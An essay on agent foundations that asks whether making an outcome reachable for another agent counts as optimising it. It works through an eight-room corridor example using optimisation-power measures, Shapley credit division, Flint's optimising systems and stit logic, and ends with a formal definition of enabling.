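# Whether making an outcome reachable counts as optimising it

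## The question and an example of eight rooms

People who study agents commonly use "optimisation" to mean pushing the world towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering. Much useful activity does not push in any obvious way. A locksmith who opens a door or a teacher who explains a method makes a result possible, and somebody else then decides whether it comes about. It is unclear whether such work is also optimisation or a different activity on which optimisation depends. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the theory of minds and agents, posed this question in *Possibilizing vs. actualizing* (tsvibt, 2022), a short essay he describes as closer to research notes than to exposition.

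Most of the vocabulary needed here comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity, usually a person, capable of deliberation and action. An option is something the agent could choose. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, outcomes are the good or bad happenings that ultimately matter to the agent. The outcome depends also on features of the world that the agent does not control. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella is an option, and the weather determines whether the outcome is a comfortable stroll or a miserable wet one. A preference ordering ranks items from least to most preferred, with ties allowed. Decision theorists mostly order options, while writers on optimisation order outcomes.

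In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) used such an ordering to measure how strongly an agent has optimised. The smaller the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved, the stronger the optimisation. By this measure, an agent that achieves the single best outcome in a million has optimised far more strongly than one that achieves an outcome somewhere in the better half.

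Optimisation does not require a mind that holds the ordering of states. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), a primer for newcomers, treats a space probe rolling to the bottom of a crater as a simple case of optimisation, with lower positions ranking higher. A more elaborate example in the primer is a rocket that carries samples from another planet back to Earth. In this framework, a state's rank does not depend on what the state will lead to. A sample sitting in the rocket before launch ranks no higher than a sample that blew up on the way, because neither is safely on Earth.

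Someone who fuels the rocket has done something the whole mission depends on but has moved nothing up the ordering. But Yudkowsky was willing to call a Toyota Corolla an optimised object, given a way to measure how useful a thing is for further ends, even though people attach little value to the car for its own sake. So a person can accept all of this vocabulary and still not know whether preparing counts as optimising.

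### Two definitions and a doubt

Benson-Tilsen calls preparation "possibilizing", which he defines as making something possible for an agent to do. This includes setting the stage, gathering resources and tools, gaining understanding or skill, making plans and getting other agents on board. "Actualizing" is when an agent actually does something: achieving a goal, having an impact, or "delivering a payload".

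Plainer words exist for both. "Enabling", which is on his own list of alternatives, means making an outcome possible for an agent without ensuring that it happens. "Bringing about" means acting so that an outcome happens when it need not have. His wording doesn't include the condition that enabling must not ensure the outcome, but the definition needs it. Somebody who pushes a swimmer into a pool makes it possible for the swimmer to be wet, since whatever is actual is possible, but nobody would call that enabling.

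He finds the distinction very intuitive but says it is not clear whether there is anything behind the intuition. He asks for a better "analysis or dissolution" of it, meaning either a statement of the difference or an explanation of why people feel one where none exists. The essay lists ten ways of drawing the line, including reversibility, and nine reasons for thinking there is no line, the bluntest being that it is all just optimisation. The next year, in *A hermeneutic net for agency*, Benson-Tilsen (2023) defended starting from half-formed ideas like this one. He argued that a formal substitute that captures only part of an intuition can lose the part that made the intuition worth following.

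The 2022 essay asks whether there is a principled, or at least useful, distinction between enabling and bringing about, and whether an agent can make a large effect on the world possible without bringing about large effects. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other. The distinction could be sharp but of little practical use if enabling something large always required bringing about something large along the way. For example, a reservoir lets farmers water their fields in August, but filling it floods a valley.

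He cares about the question because of safety, and remarks in a parenthesis that enabling an outcome seems safer than bringing it about. He gives no argument for this, but an obvious one is that if the enabler has bad aims or bad judgement, another agent still has to act, and can decline. How much protection this gives depends on the other agent. It gives little when someone hands out matches in a nursery, because the children may well light them.

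The parenthesis belongs to a larger project. In *Fundamental question*, Benson-Tilsen (2023) asks what determines the effects of a mind, with the eventual aim of creating minds whose large effects people can specify. He defines those effects as the differences between the world with the mind in it and the world as it would have been without it. These include differences that depend on someone else's decision. If a locksmith opens a door, and a thief who had no other way in walks through it, the theft is among the locksmith's effects. An enabler's effects can therefore be as large as anyone's, so a defender of the view that enabling is safer needs an argument that doesn't rest on their size. The direction of a mind's effects, which is the subject of Benson-Tilsen's question, is a more promising basis, because the person who walks through an open door helps determine it.

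### From a footstep to a concept

Benson-Tilsen's first example in the 2022 essay is a problem for his own definition of enabling. A step along a path makes the next step possible and helps make later ones possible. It is also a movement forward, which the walker brings about. Every step therefore meets the definition. But he thinks a step is intuitively "mere progress", so the definition is incomplete.

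The walking example lacks a separation between the preparation and what it prepares for. Each step is the same sort of thing as the next, and the walker prepares for the next one by taking this one. Without a further condition, nearly every act would count as enabling, since nearly every act is a precondition for something the agent does afterwards. His other examples all contain a separation, though it differs from case to case.

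Speed cubers, who race to solve a Rubik's cube, look at the cube and put it down before picking it up again to turn its faces. They have to work out the turns before they make them, and competition rules separate these two steps unusually precisely. The World Cube Association's *WCA Regulations* (2025) give a competitor less than 15 seconds to inspect the cube and start the solve. During inspection she may pick up the cube and rotate the whole of it, but turning a face disqualifies the attempt. She then puts the cube on the mat and starts the timer without touching the cube.

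The officials can be this strict because they define a move as a change in the state of the puzzle, and rotating the whole cube does not change its state. The clock separates preparation from performance less consistently. Blindfolded solving has no inspection period, so time spent memorising the cube counts as part of the solve, although moves are still banned during memorisation. The same mental work would be preparation in an event with an inspection period. Outside competitions, even moves are allowed while thinking. A person can "think with the cube", trying turns to see what happens and sometimes backtracking, and Benson-Tilsen concedes that this blurs the distinction.

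When a house is complicated, the planning and the building happen in different places. The builder looks at the site, goes away to think and draw, and comes back to build. Engineers who attempt something beyond the reach of existing designs make a similar separation, though not necessarily a physical one. They drop all but the most necessary constraints, find an abstract design that satisfies those, and then construct a new detailed design that implements the abstract one.

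Words and concepts are even less tied to any particular use. A new word makes it possible to express some thoughts, and a new concept makes good predictions and good designs possible. Benson-Tilsen's example of a concept is chromatic dispersion, the fact that glass bends light of different colours by different amounts. A lens maker without the concept sees images with strange coloured blurring, does not know why, and will have trouble telling how badly a new lens will blur without making and testing it. Whoever came up with the concept need not have been thinking of any lens, which makes this the furthest of his examples from the footstep.

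A proof of concept is harder to classify. A programmer who is unsure whether a program is feasible starts with the least certain part and writes the crudest version that works. Someone who has never made a website, for example, first checks whether she can get anything to appear at a web address. The result may do nothing that anybody wants, but it shows that the project can go ahead. In one sense she could have made the website all along, and much of what changed is that she now knows she can. "Possible" in the definition therefore conflates what an agent could do with what she knows she could do, although people don't use an option that they all believe is closed to them.

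### Enabling oneself and enabling others

In most of these cases, the person who prepares also acts. A cuber inspects the cube and turns it a few seconds later with the same aim, so she will very likely use what she worked out. Enabling one's later self therefore looks much like the first part of acting. It also offers little safety, because the agent whose aims were in doubt is the one who then acts. The more important case involves two agents, an enabler who changes the options and a chooser who then picks among them.

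Later selves are not always so dependable. Decision theorists use the story of Ulysses, who has to sail past an island of sweet-singing sirens. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he can sail unrestrained and, once he hears the song, choose between going home to Ithaca and staying on the island indefinitely. Or he can have himself tied to the mast, which leaves him no further choices, and the ship carries him to Ithaca. Someone who distrusts what he will want in an hour is in much the same position towards his later self as towards a stranger. Tying himself to the mast is the opposite of enabling, because it secures one outcome by removing the others.

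### The eight rooms

We can count these differences in a small example. Eight rooms along a corridor are numbered from 1 (the best) to 8 (the worst). Doors 7 and 8 are open. The other six are locked, and Al has the keys. Bea is about to enter one of the open rooms, and the outcome is the room she ends up in. Before she moves, Al does one of four things.

| What Al does | Rooms Bea can end in | How many |
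|---|---|---|
| Waits | 7, 8 | 2 |
| Unlocks every door | 1 to 8 | 8 |
| Unlocks door 1 only | 1, 7, 8 | 3 |
| Carries Bea into room 1 and shuts her in | 1 | 1 |

A room is reachable if at least one course of action open to Bea takes her there. Unlocking anything increases the number of reachable rooms, and carrying her off reduces it, but room 1 becomes reachable in all three cases.

Carrying Bea into room 1 counts as bringing about an outcome on any reading. The dispute is over whether unlocking doors also counts. If Al unlocks every door, his act doesn't favour any room over another. If he unlocks only door 1, he picks out the top-ranked room and leaves five others locked, which looks much more like aiming at an outcome. In both cases Bea can still walk into room 8.

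A few details of the set-up matter later. The outcomes are rooms, not lock positions. Al does cause a lock to turn, so whether he is enabling an outcome or bringing it about depends on which outcome is meant. Similarly, whether a competitor's handling of a cube counts as a move depends on how the cube's state is defined. Bea can see which doors are open, so the problem of possibilities that nobody knows about doesn't arise. The ranking is given, and Bea need not share it.

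The example also doesn't specify how Bea picks a room. The outcome depends on her habits of choice, which Al doesn't control, just as someone deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't control the weather. But Al may know her habits. If he knows that she always takes the lowest-numbered open room, unlocking door 1 will put her in room 1 as reliably as carrying her there. All that remains of her choice is two other open doors that she was never going to use.

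## What measures of optimisation say about an unused option

Suppose Al unlocks all six locked doors and Bea walks into room 8 anyway. She could have done that if he had kept the keys in his pocket. It is tempting to conclude that he optimised nothing, and the reasoning is short:

1. An activity optimises only if it raises the rank of what happens.
2. An option that nobody takes changes nothing that happens.
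3. So adding an option that nobody takes optimises nothing.

The argument is valid, but it cannot show that enabling is never optimisation, because Al's work would have changed what happened if Bea had walked into room 1. At most, it shows that enabling counts as optimisation only when someone uses the option. Benson-Tilsen doubts the distinction partly for a similar reason. He argues that enabling is just hypothetical bringing about, and that it has its full effect when someone uses the earlier work.

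An unused option can still change what happens. An employee who turns down a rival firm's offer, for example, may get a pay rise because of it. But this requires somebody to react to the option without taking it, and nobody in the corridor does that. The argument about Al therefore depends on the claim that optimising means raising the rank of what happens. We can test that claim with numbers using Yudkowsky's measure.

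### Counting the rooms

The measure starts from the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and *Measuring Optimization Power* turns that fraction into bits with a logarithm. If there are N possible outcomes, and n(x) of them rank at least as high as outcome x, then

optimisation power of x = log₂(N / n(x))

Each extra bit halves the size of the target. Of the eight rooms, k are at least as good as room k, including room k itself, so room k scores log₂(8/k) bits. Room 1 scores 3 bits, room 2 scores 2, room 4 scores 1, room 7 scores 0.19 and room 8 scores 0.

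If Al unlocks every door, the score is 3 bits if Bea enters room 1 and 0 if she enters room 8. An unused option earns nothing, as the argument predicts, but the score for Al's act depends on what Bea does afterwards. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Oldenziel, 2023) gives an action the average score of the outcomes it might lead to. If Bea picks at random among the open rooms, unlocking every door averages 1.09 bits and waiting averages 0.10. On this version, Al has optimised as soon as he unlocks the doors, as long as there is some chance that Bea will use what he has opened.

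Counting also requires someone to decide which outcomes to count, and the list of eight includes six rooms that Bea could not enter before Al arrived. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that if "the laws of physics continue unbroken" is at the top of the list, above a huge number of ways in which they might break, anyone looks like a superb optimiser. Similarly, if we add a thousand sealed rooms to the corridor, all worse than room 8, then room 8 scores almost 7 bits instead of 0, though Bea is no better off.

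### A default that gives the new option no chance

Probabilities can replace the count. The default distribution gives the probability of each outcome if the agent in question does nothing. The sealed rooms then drop out, because their probability is zero. The formula becomes

optimisation power of x = −log₂(default probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

A score of two bits now means that an outcome at least this good had a one in four chance of happening by default. If Al waits, Bea enters room 7 or room 8 with equal probability, so room 8 scores 0 bits and room 7 scores 1 bit. Room 1 had probability zero, so its score is infinite.

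The infinite score reflects a breakdown in the measure and doesn't show that enabling is strong optimisation. Rooms 2 to 6 also had probability zero, so they score infinity too, and the measure doesn't distinguish the best room from the sixth best. Any act that gives Bea even a slight chance of entering one of the six has an infinite average score, and so does carrying her into room 1. The formula measures how surprising success would be without the agent's help, so it gives no useful comparison when success without help was impossible.

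One reply under the same post gives the example of a room-tidying robot. Its builder assigns a probability of 1 in 2,048 to the room being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits by tidying it. The reply adds that the default probability must never be exactly zero, which is standard practice among people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

The same repair works for the corridor, but the score of a new possibility then depends almost entirely on a guess about how likely it was to arise by itself. If Bea had a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting into room 1 without help, and no chance of getting into the other locked rooms, Al's unlocking scores 10 bits when she enters room 1. If the chance was one in a million, it scores about 20 bits, although Al turns the same key. The extra 10 bits reflect the quality of the lock or somebody's confidence in it. There is some sense in this,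 since opening a bank vault is harder than opening a garden gate. But for a new concept, such as chromatic dispersion before anyone had thought of it, nobody has a good way to guess how likely it was to arise by itself.

Another commenter objects that the measure does not account for how hard a result was to get. If one button produces the best possible world by the presser's own ranking and the button next to it produces a taco, both are equally easy to press, yet pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation. The commenter considers fixing this with a default on which tacos are likelier in Berkeley than in a desert, but answers that finding the right default is "the entire problem". The commenter was replying to a defender of the measure, who had said that it measures how much optimisation there is, as length measures how much of an object there is, but does not define optimisation.

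The buttons weaken the argument against counting enabling as optimisation, whether or not this objection to the measure succeeds. Somebody connected the first button to the best possible world, which was presumably the hard part, but the outcome's rank rises only when someone presses the button. A rule that credits only the act that raises the rank would therefore give all the credit to pressing the button.

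### Expected utility and least disturbance

A few months later, MacDermott and Oldenziel asked what conditions a good measure should meet. They replaced the ordering with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number and so shows how much better one outcome is than another. Their measures take three inputs: the default distribution, the distribution that results from the action, and the utility function. They wrote down six formal conditions:

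- Small changes in the inputs never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number does not change the score.
- Adding the same number to all the utilities does not change it either.
- The score is zero if the action leaves average utility where it was.
- An action with a higher average utility gets a higher score.
- The score of a gamble between two results is the corresponding average of their scores.

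They added an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It should offer some insight that utilities alone do not.

Yudkowsky's measure fails several of these. If three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default, an action that guarantees the middle one has an average utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin flip between the worst and the best has an average utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average. In the corridor, waiting scores half a bit on average when it is the default, although it changes nothing.

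The main result is that only one family of measures meets all six formal conditions. Every member is the average of the utility function itself, shifted so that the default averages zero and rescaled in some continuous way. The simplest version is

(average utility after the action − average utility by default) / (utility of a − utility of b)

where a and b are two fixed outcomes and a is the better one. This is expected utility with a convenient zero and unit. MacDermott and Oldenziel take the result as moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet the six conditions and also be interesting. A subtler choice of scale might still prove them wrong.

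A measure based on expected utility still works when an action adds new options. Suppose room 1 is worth 7, room 2 is worth 6, and so on down to 0 for room 8. If Bea picks at random, she gets an average of 0.5 by waiting and 3.5 by unlocking every door. Dividing the gain of 3 by the gap of 7 between the best and worst rooms gives a score of 0.43. The score is finite because the formula never divides by the default probability of the new room.

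Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up the condition about gambles instead. His proposal starts with a measure of disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the probabilities away from the default, for better or worse. The amount of optimisation is then the least disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good. Any disturbance beyond that is wasted motion. To measure disturbance he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two distributions. If p is the default and q is the new distribution,

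D(p‖q) = sum over outcomes x of p(x) × log₂(p(x) / q(x))

The score is the smallest D(p‖q) among all distributions q whose average utility is at least as high as the one achieved. A separate term covers actions that make things worse.

The table gives new calculations for Al's four acts, with the same utilities and with Bea picking at random among the open rooms.

| What Al does | Counting (bits) | Waiting as default (bits) | Normalised expected utility | Least disturbance (bits) |
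|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlocks every door | 1.09 | infinite | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Unlocks door 1 only | 1.06 | infinite | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Carries Bea into room 1 | 3 | infinite | 0.93 | infinite |

Garrabrant's approach does distinguish between Al opening every door and Al aiming for a particular outcome. Unlocking every door disturbs the default by 2 bits, but 0.89 bits would have been enough to achieve the same average utility, so more than half of the disturbance is wasted. Unlocking only door 1 wastes almost none.

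An infinite score in the last column means that an action guarantees the best outcome. It doesn't show that Al brought the outcome about, even though carrying Bea off is the only action in the column with an infinite score. Shutting Bea in room 3 forces the outcome just as much, but scores only 1.70 bits. If Bea always takes the lowest-numbered open room, unlocking door 1 also scores infinity, because it guarantees the best outcome.

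None of these measures can distinguish enabling an outcome from bringing it about, because they score an action only by the distribution of outcomes it produces. Two actions that lead to the same probabilities get the same score, whether or not anyone made a choice between the action and the outcome.

### Dividing the credit

When Bea enters room 1 after Al has unlocked every door, the outcome scores 3 bits by counting. If Al and Bea were each credited with all 3 bits, their scores would add up to 6 bits for a 3-bit outcome. MacDermott and Oldenziel leave open how to score sequences of optimising events, and consider this the most interesting direction for further work. They suggest that the score for a whole sequence might have to equal the sum of the scores for its stages.

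The stages add up to the same total in either order, but Al's and Bea's shares of the credit depend on whose contribution we count first. If we count Al's first, he raises the average from 0.10 to 1.09 bits by unlocking the doors, and Bea raises it to 3 by choosing well, so Al gets 0.99 bits and Bea gets 1.91. If we count Bea's good judgement first, with only doors 7 and 8 open, choosing well raises the score from 0.10 to 0.19 bits, and Al's keys add the remaining 2.81.

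The Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games, removes the dependence on order by averaging. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the average marginal contribution of each party over all the groups it could join. It is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable parties get equal shares, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and shares from separate games can be added together. With two parties,

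Al's share = ½ × (gain from adding Al alone) + ½ × (gain from adding Al to Bea)

Here "adding Al" means that he unlocks every door instead of waiting, and "adding Bea" means that she takes the best open room instead of picking at random. Al's gains are 0.99 and 2.81 bits, so his share, the average of his two gains, is about 1.90 bits. Bea's gains are 0.10 and 1.91 bits, so her share is about 1.00. This division is an original calculation, not a published result. Al, the enabler, gets almost twice as much credit as Bea, the chooser, although he never pushed her towards any room.

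The shares depend heavily on how we assume Bea chooses by default. If we assume she always picks the worst open room, Al gets 1.40 bits and Bea gets 1.60. If we assume her actual habit of picking the best one, Al gets 2.81 bits and Bea gets none, because her choice is the same as the default.

The same rule can give credit for an option that nobody used. Suppose Al unlocks every door, Bea insists on room 8, and the baseline is again a Bea who picks at random. Al's share is then about 0.50 bits, and Bea's is about −0.59. Al's share comes entirely from the baseline, in which Bea might have used the open doors. Someone who thinks optimisation concerns only what actually happens will reject that credit, but then has to explain why a builder of fire escapes has achieved nothing until there is a fire.

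Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, face the same problem when a program takes many steps before a reward arrives. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies a version of the Shapley value to the separate steps. In one test, a program in a small grid world has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Picking up the key earned no immediate reward but received about as much credit as unlocking the door five steps later.

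Credit depended on the baseline here too. When the baseline was random behaviour, almost all the steps on the way to the goal received similar credit. When it was a program that can navigate but ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost none, because the navigator would have taken them anyway. Li and colleagues conclude that their values measure credit only relative to a baseline.

In another of their examples, the first move leads either to a branch where the last move determines the reward or to one where a coin flip does. Their method gives the first move more credit when it leads to the branch where the last move matters. Such a first move is close to what Al does for Bea, although in these tests the same program both enables the choice and makes it.

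When several agents are involved, one can also ask how an action had its effect. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits an action's total effect into a part that passes through agents' later actions and a part that passes through the state of the world. In one simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. Had the clinician overridden the assistant at one step, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82%. The paper attributes 45.6% of that effect to how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and the rest to the patient's changed condition.

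We can use their method to find a difference that the optimisation measures miss. Suppose Bea enters room 7 if Al waits. If Al unlocks door 1 but we hold Bea's movements fixed, she still walks to room 7, so unlocking the door has no effect on where she ends up. If he instead carries her into room 1 and shuts her in, she ends up there even if she makes the same attempt to walk to room 7. Heading for door 1 doesn't get her into room 1 either if Al has left the door locked. Enabling changes the outcome only if Al unlocks the door and Bea chooses to go through it, which makes it hard to split the credit between them.

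### Asking about the whole system

Looking for the optimiser may be a mistake. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting arrangements towards a small set of target arrangements, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom even after a nudge. Flint's definition concerns how reliably the system reaches the target arrangements, whereas Yudkowsky's measure concerns how improbable the final arrangement is.

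Al and Bea can form an optimising system together. Suppose Bea wants to be in room 1 and Al stays in the corridor with his keys. If a passer-by locks door 1 again, Al unlocks it. If someone leads Bea to the far end of the corridor, she walks back. From many starting points, the system ends with Bea in room 1. If Bea instead wanders at random, Al's keys give her no tendency to end up in any particular room. Al and the locks still form an optimising system, since locked doors tend to become unlocked while he is around, but that system's target is unlocked doors, not Bea's location.

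If Al leaves after unlocking the doors, they are more like a bottle cap, because they would not unlock themselves if someone locked them again. Daniel Filan, who writes about AI alignment, used bottle caps to challenge definitions of optimisation that would count them as optimisers. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but on Flint's account the bottle and cap are not an optimising system, partly because spilled water does not return to the bottle.

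Filan also asks whether a person's liver optimises for money, since the person could not earn any without it. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, that the liver is a necessary part of it, and that we cannot in general single out one part as the optimiser. Asking which part is responsible is like asking whether the planet or the star is orbiting. If Flint is right, "Does Al optimise?" may have no answer, and the premise about what an activity must do to count as optimising is a poor place to start.

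This goes a little too far for Al and Bea. Flint allows that some systems divide fairly cleanly, such as a robot and the vase it moves, and two people with separate plans are easier to tell apart than a liver and its owner. The distinction also matters a great deal to someone who wants to change which room Bea ends up in, because he needs to know whether to talk to her or to Al.

Flint's definition creates a more serious problem for the argument, because under it an unused option can raise the degree of optimisation. He compares the ball in the valley with a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. The robot could lift the ball over a barrier, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance, and Flint counts it as a stronger case of optimisation. When no barrier appears, the robot's ability goes unused and the ball rolls down as it would alone.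 The outcome ranks the same, but the degree of optimisation is higher with the robot.

In the corridor, the equivalent would be a second door into room 1. Bea uses the first door and never the second, but she could still get in if somebody blocked the first. On Flint's account, whoever unlocked the second door strengthened the optimising system without changing where Bea went. So if Flint is right about what optimisation is, the premise that optimising requires raising the rank of what happens is false. Not every unused option strengthens an optimising system, though, since opening doors for someone who wanders at random makes no target more secure.

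### Picking from a list and steering along a path

Whether the premise is plausible also depends on the kind of optimisation. Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimisation" for two different things. A selection process, such as a computer search for a good design, can try many candidates, learn how good each one is and output the best. Looking at one candidate does not change the others, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path. It cannot go back to try another, and each decision affects what it can do next.

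Yudkowsky's count suits selection, where the list of candidates is explicit and a random pick from it is an obvious baseline. In control, the alternatives are counterfactual, and the right unoptimised baseline is much less clear. Bea's walk down the corridor is a control problem if she enters one room and stays there. Counting eight rooms treats her as selecting from a list that already included everything behind the locked doors.

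On the selection view, removing a candidate that was rejected doesn't change the result. If Bea looks into several rooms and takes the best, she would make the same choice without any one of the rooms she rejected. Now suppose that all eight doors start locked and that Al doesn't know which room is which. If he opens two doors at random and Bea takes the better room, its number averages 3. If he opens four, it averages 1.8, and if he opens all eight, it is always 1. Each extra door improves the expected result even though Bea uses only one room, so the claim that an unused option changes nothing is misleading about the policy of opening doors, although it is correct about each rejected room after the fact.

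On the control view, changing what will be available later is part of optimising. A chess player who brings out her bishop early gains moves that she did not have before, though she has not yet won anything and will never play some of those moves. We would still say that she was optimising before checkmate. Demski admits to having no precise definition of the two kinds of optimisation, and many systems combine them, as when a chess program searches through possible moves to choose one. But on either view, the premise about rank is plausible only if it concerns an act's expected effect and not just its actual effect.

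### Whether it is all just optimisation

One objection on Benson-Tilsen's list, "It's all just optimization", is therefore partly right. Using an option can raise the rank of the outcome, and even the chance that somebody will use it can raise the average. Defenders of the distinction between enabling and optimising should not claim that enabling is entirely separate from optimisation.

Getting the same score on these measures does not show that enabling an outcome is the same as bringing it about. Suppose Bea always takes the lowest-numbered open room. Unlocking every door, unlocking only door 1, and carrying her into room 1 would each put her in room 1 for certain, and every measure in the table gives the three acts identical scores.

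Suppose Bea decides, after Al has acted, that she would rather be in room 6. If he unlocked every door, she goes to room 6. If he unlocked only door 1, room 6 is still closed to her, but she can refuse room 1. If he shut her in room 1, she stays there. Flint calls a system retargetable if a very small change to it, such as changing a few of a robot's memory cells, gives it a new target. The corridor is retargetable through Bea's preferences if Al unlocked every door, but not if he shut her in room 1.

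Carrying Bea in is also the only one of the three acts that lets Al ensure she ends up in room 1, whatever she wants. Unlocking every door is the only one that makes many different rooms easier to reach. All three acts can be optimisation, even though they differ in how much they leave to Bea.

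## The difference between bringing about, being able to ensure and making reachable

If we draw the possible futures as a tree, we can say exactly how much each of Al's acts leaves to Bea, without scores or probabilities. Müller sets out the standard version in *Branching in the landscape of possibilities*. The points on the tree are moments, and a history is one complete path through the tree. The tree branches only towards the future. A fact is settled at a moment if it holds on every history that passes through that moment.

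In the corridor, Al chooses first and Bea chooses second. For each of Al's four acts, there is one history for each room Bea can then end up in, which makes fourteen in all.

*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) describes choosing as limiting the possible courses of events. This applies even to enabling, which people usually think of as opening things up. Al never adds a history to the tree. Fourteen are possible before he acts, and only eight after he unlocks every door. Eight seems like a lot only because waiting would have left two. He changes who settles the outcome. At first it was up to Al whether Bea could get into room 3, and once the door is open it is up to her whether she goes in.

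### Bringing about

The logic of "seeing to it that", or stit logic, adds agents to the tree. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who analysed doing in a similar way around 1100. Belnap developed the modern version with Michael Perloff and Ming Xu. At each moment, an agent's possible choices divide the histories into groups. The agent picks a group but not a history within it. Al's four acts are four such groups. Someone asleep has only one group and so no real choice.

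In *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, Lorini and Sartor (2014) compare two versions of seeing to it. In the simpler one, named after Brian Chellas, an agent sees to it that S if S holds on every history in the group she picks. This awkwardly implies that everyone sees to it that two and two make four. The other version, which John Horty and Belnap studied in *The deliberative stit*, adds that S must not already be settled, so S must fail to hold on at least one history through that moment. This second version matches the meaning of bringing about used so far.

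Al therefore brings it about that Bea is in room 1 if he carries her there, but not if he unlocks the door, since she may walk into room 8. This holds even if he couldn't have guaranteed that she would be elsewhere. Belnap shows that an agent can see to something even if her only alternative was to leave it to chance. If Al's only options were to carry Bea into room 1 or unlock every door, carrying her would still bring it about that she is in room 1.

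Belnap's own version starts from a result and identifies the earlier choice that guaranteed it. If Al unlocks every door and Bea enters room 1, only Bea saw to it that she is there. If Al carries her in instead, then he saw to it and she did not. These answers don't depend on assumptions about how Bea usually chooses, whereas the shares of bits calculated with the Shapley value do.

### Being able to ensure

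An agent is often able to see to something but never does so. Khaitovich (2022), in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, studies this ability separately from what agents actually do. An agent has a causal ability to achieve S if it is possible that she sees to it that S, regardless of what she wants or knows. Someone standing at a keypad has the causal ability to open the safe, because one of the codes she could type is the right one. Logicians distinguish causal ability from epistemic ability, the ability to see to something knowingly. They still disagree about how to formalise epistemic ability, but the person at the keypad doesn't have it unless she knows the code.

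*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) uses games to define ability, with the aim of checking computer systems whose parts are under different control. In this logic, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩S means that the players in group A have a strategy that makes S true whatever the other players do. The paper calls this adversarial possibility and contrasts it with collaborative possibility, where S can come true if everyone cooperates. For example, a processor may be able to read a memory cell as long as the other processors let it. A designer who wants to rule out deadlock needs a guarantee that the processor can read the cell whatever the others do.

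The same contrast separates an ensurable outcome from one that is merely reachable. If nobody else can interfere and the doors work reliably, Bea can ensure any room she can reach. If the handle of door 1 sometimes jams however she turns it, room 1 is still reachable, because she gets in on some histories if she tries, but she can't ensure it.

One of their examples resembles the corridor example. A train outside a railway gate can request permission to enter, and a controller can grant, refuse or delay the request. Once the train has permission, it can enter or give the permission up. Before the grant, neither can ensure alone that the train enters, because the controller might refuse every request and the train might never go in, but they can ensure it together. After the grant, the train can ensure it alone.

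A table shows the same thing for Al and Bea. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) presents Scott Garrabrant's framework, which represents a situation as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a world to each pair. If we treat Bea as the agent and Al as part of her environment, her options are plans for what to do in each case. Here are three of these plans, with the room that results.

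| Bea's plan | Al waits | Al unlocks every door | Al unlocks door 1 only | Al carries her into room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 if open, otherwise 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Room 5 if open, otherwise 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Always room 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Bea can ensure an outcome if one of her rows lies entirely inside it. No row contains only 1s, so before Al acts she cannot ensure that she ends up in room 1. At best, she can ensure that she ends up in room 1 or room 7. Once Al has unlocked every door, only the column for that action is left, and she can ensure that she ends up in any room she likes.

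### A definition of enabling

We can now define enabling for two agents. Al enables an outcome S for Bea if all of these hold:

- Al sees to it that Bea can ensure S.
- If Al had waited, Bea could not have ensured S.
- Al does not see to it that S.

If [Al] stands for "Al sees to it that" and ⟨⟨Bea⟩⟩ for "Bea can ensure that", then [Al]⟨⟨Bea⟩⟩S is true and [Al]S is false. Al sees to it that Bea can ensure S, but he doesn't see to it that S. If he had waited, ⟨⟨Bea⟩⟩S would have been false. Al has to act before Bea does, because he can't change her options by choosing when she does. Stit logic assumes that agents who choose at the same moment cannot take options away from one another.

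| What Al does | What he settles about Bea's room | Rooms he enables |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | It is 7 or 8 | None |
| Unlocks every door | Nothing | 1 to 6 |
| Unlocks door 1 only | It is not 2 to 6 | 1 |
| Carries Bea into room 1 | It is 1 | None |

Unlocking every door is the only act that settles nothing about where Bea ends up. Even if Al waits, he brings it about that Bea is not in room 1, because he could have let her in. An agent can bring things about by doing nothing, provided that he could have done something else.

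We need the third condition because of the case in which Al carries Bea. In Chellas's version, everybody can ensure what is already settled, so if Bea is shut in room 1, she "can ensure" that she is in room 1. We could drop the condition if we required that Bea can *deliberatively* see to S. She can do that only if some remaining history lacks S, which means that Al has not settled it.

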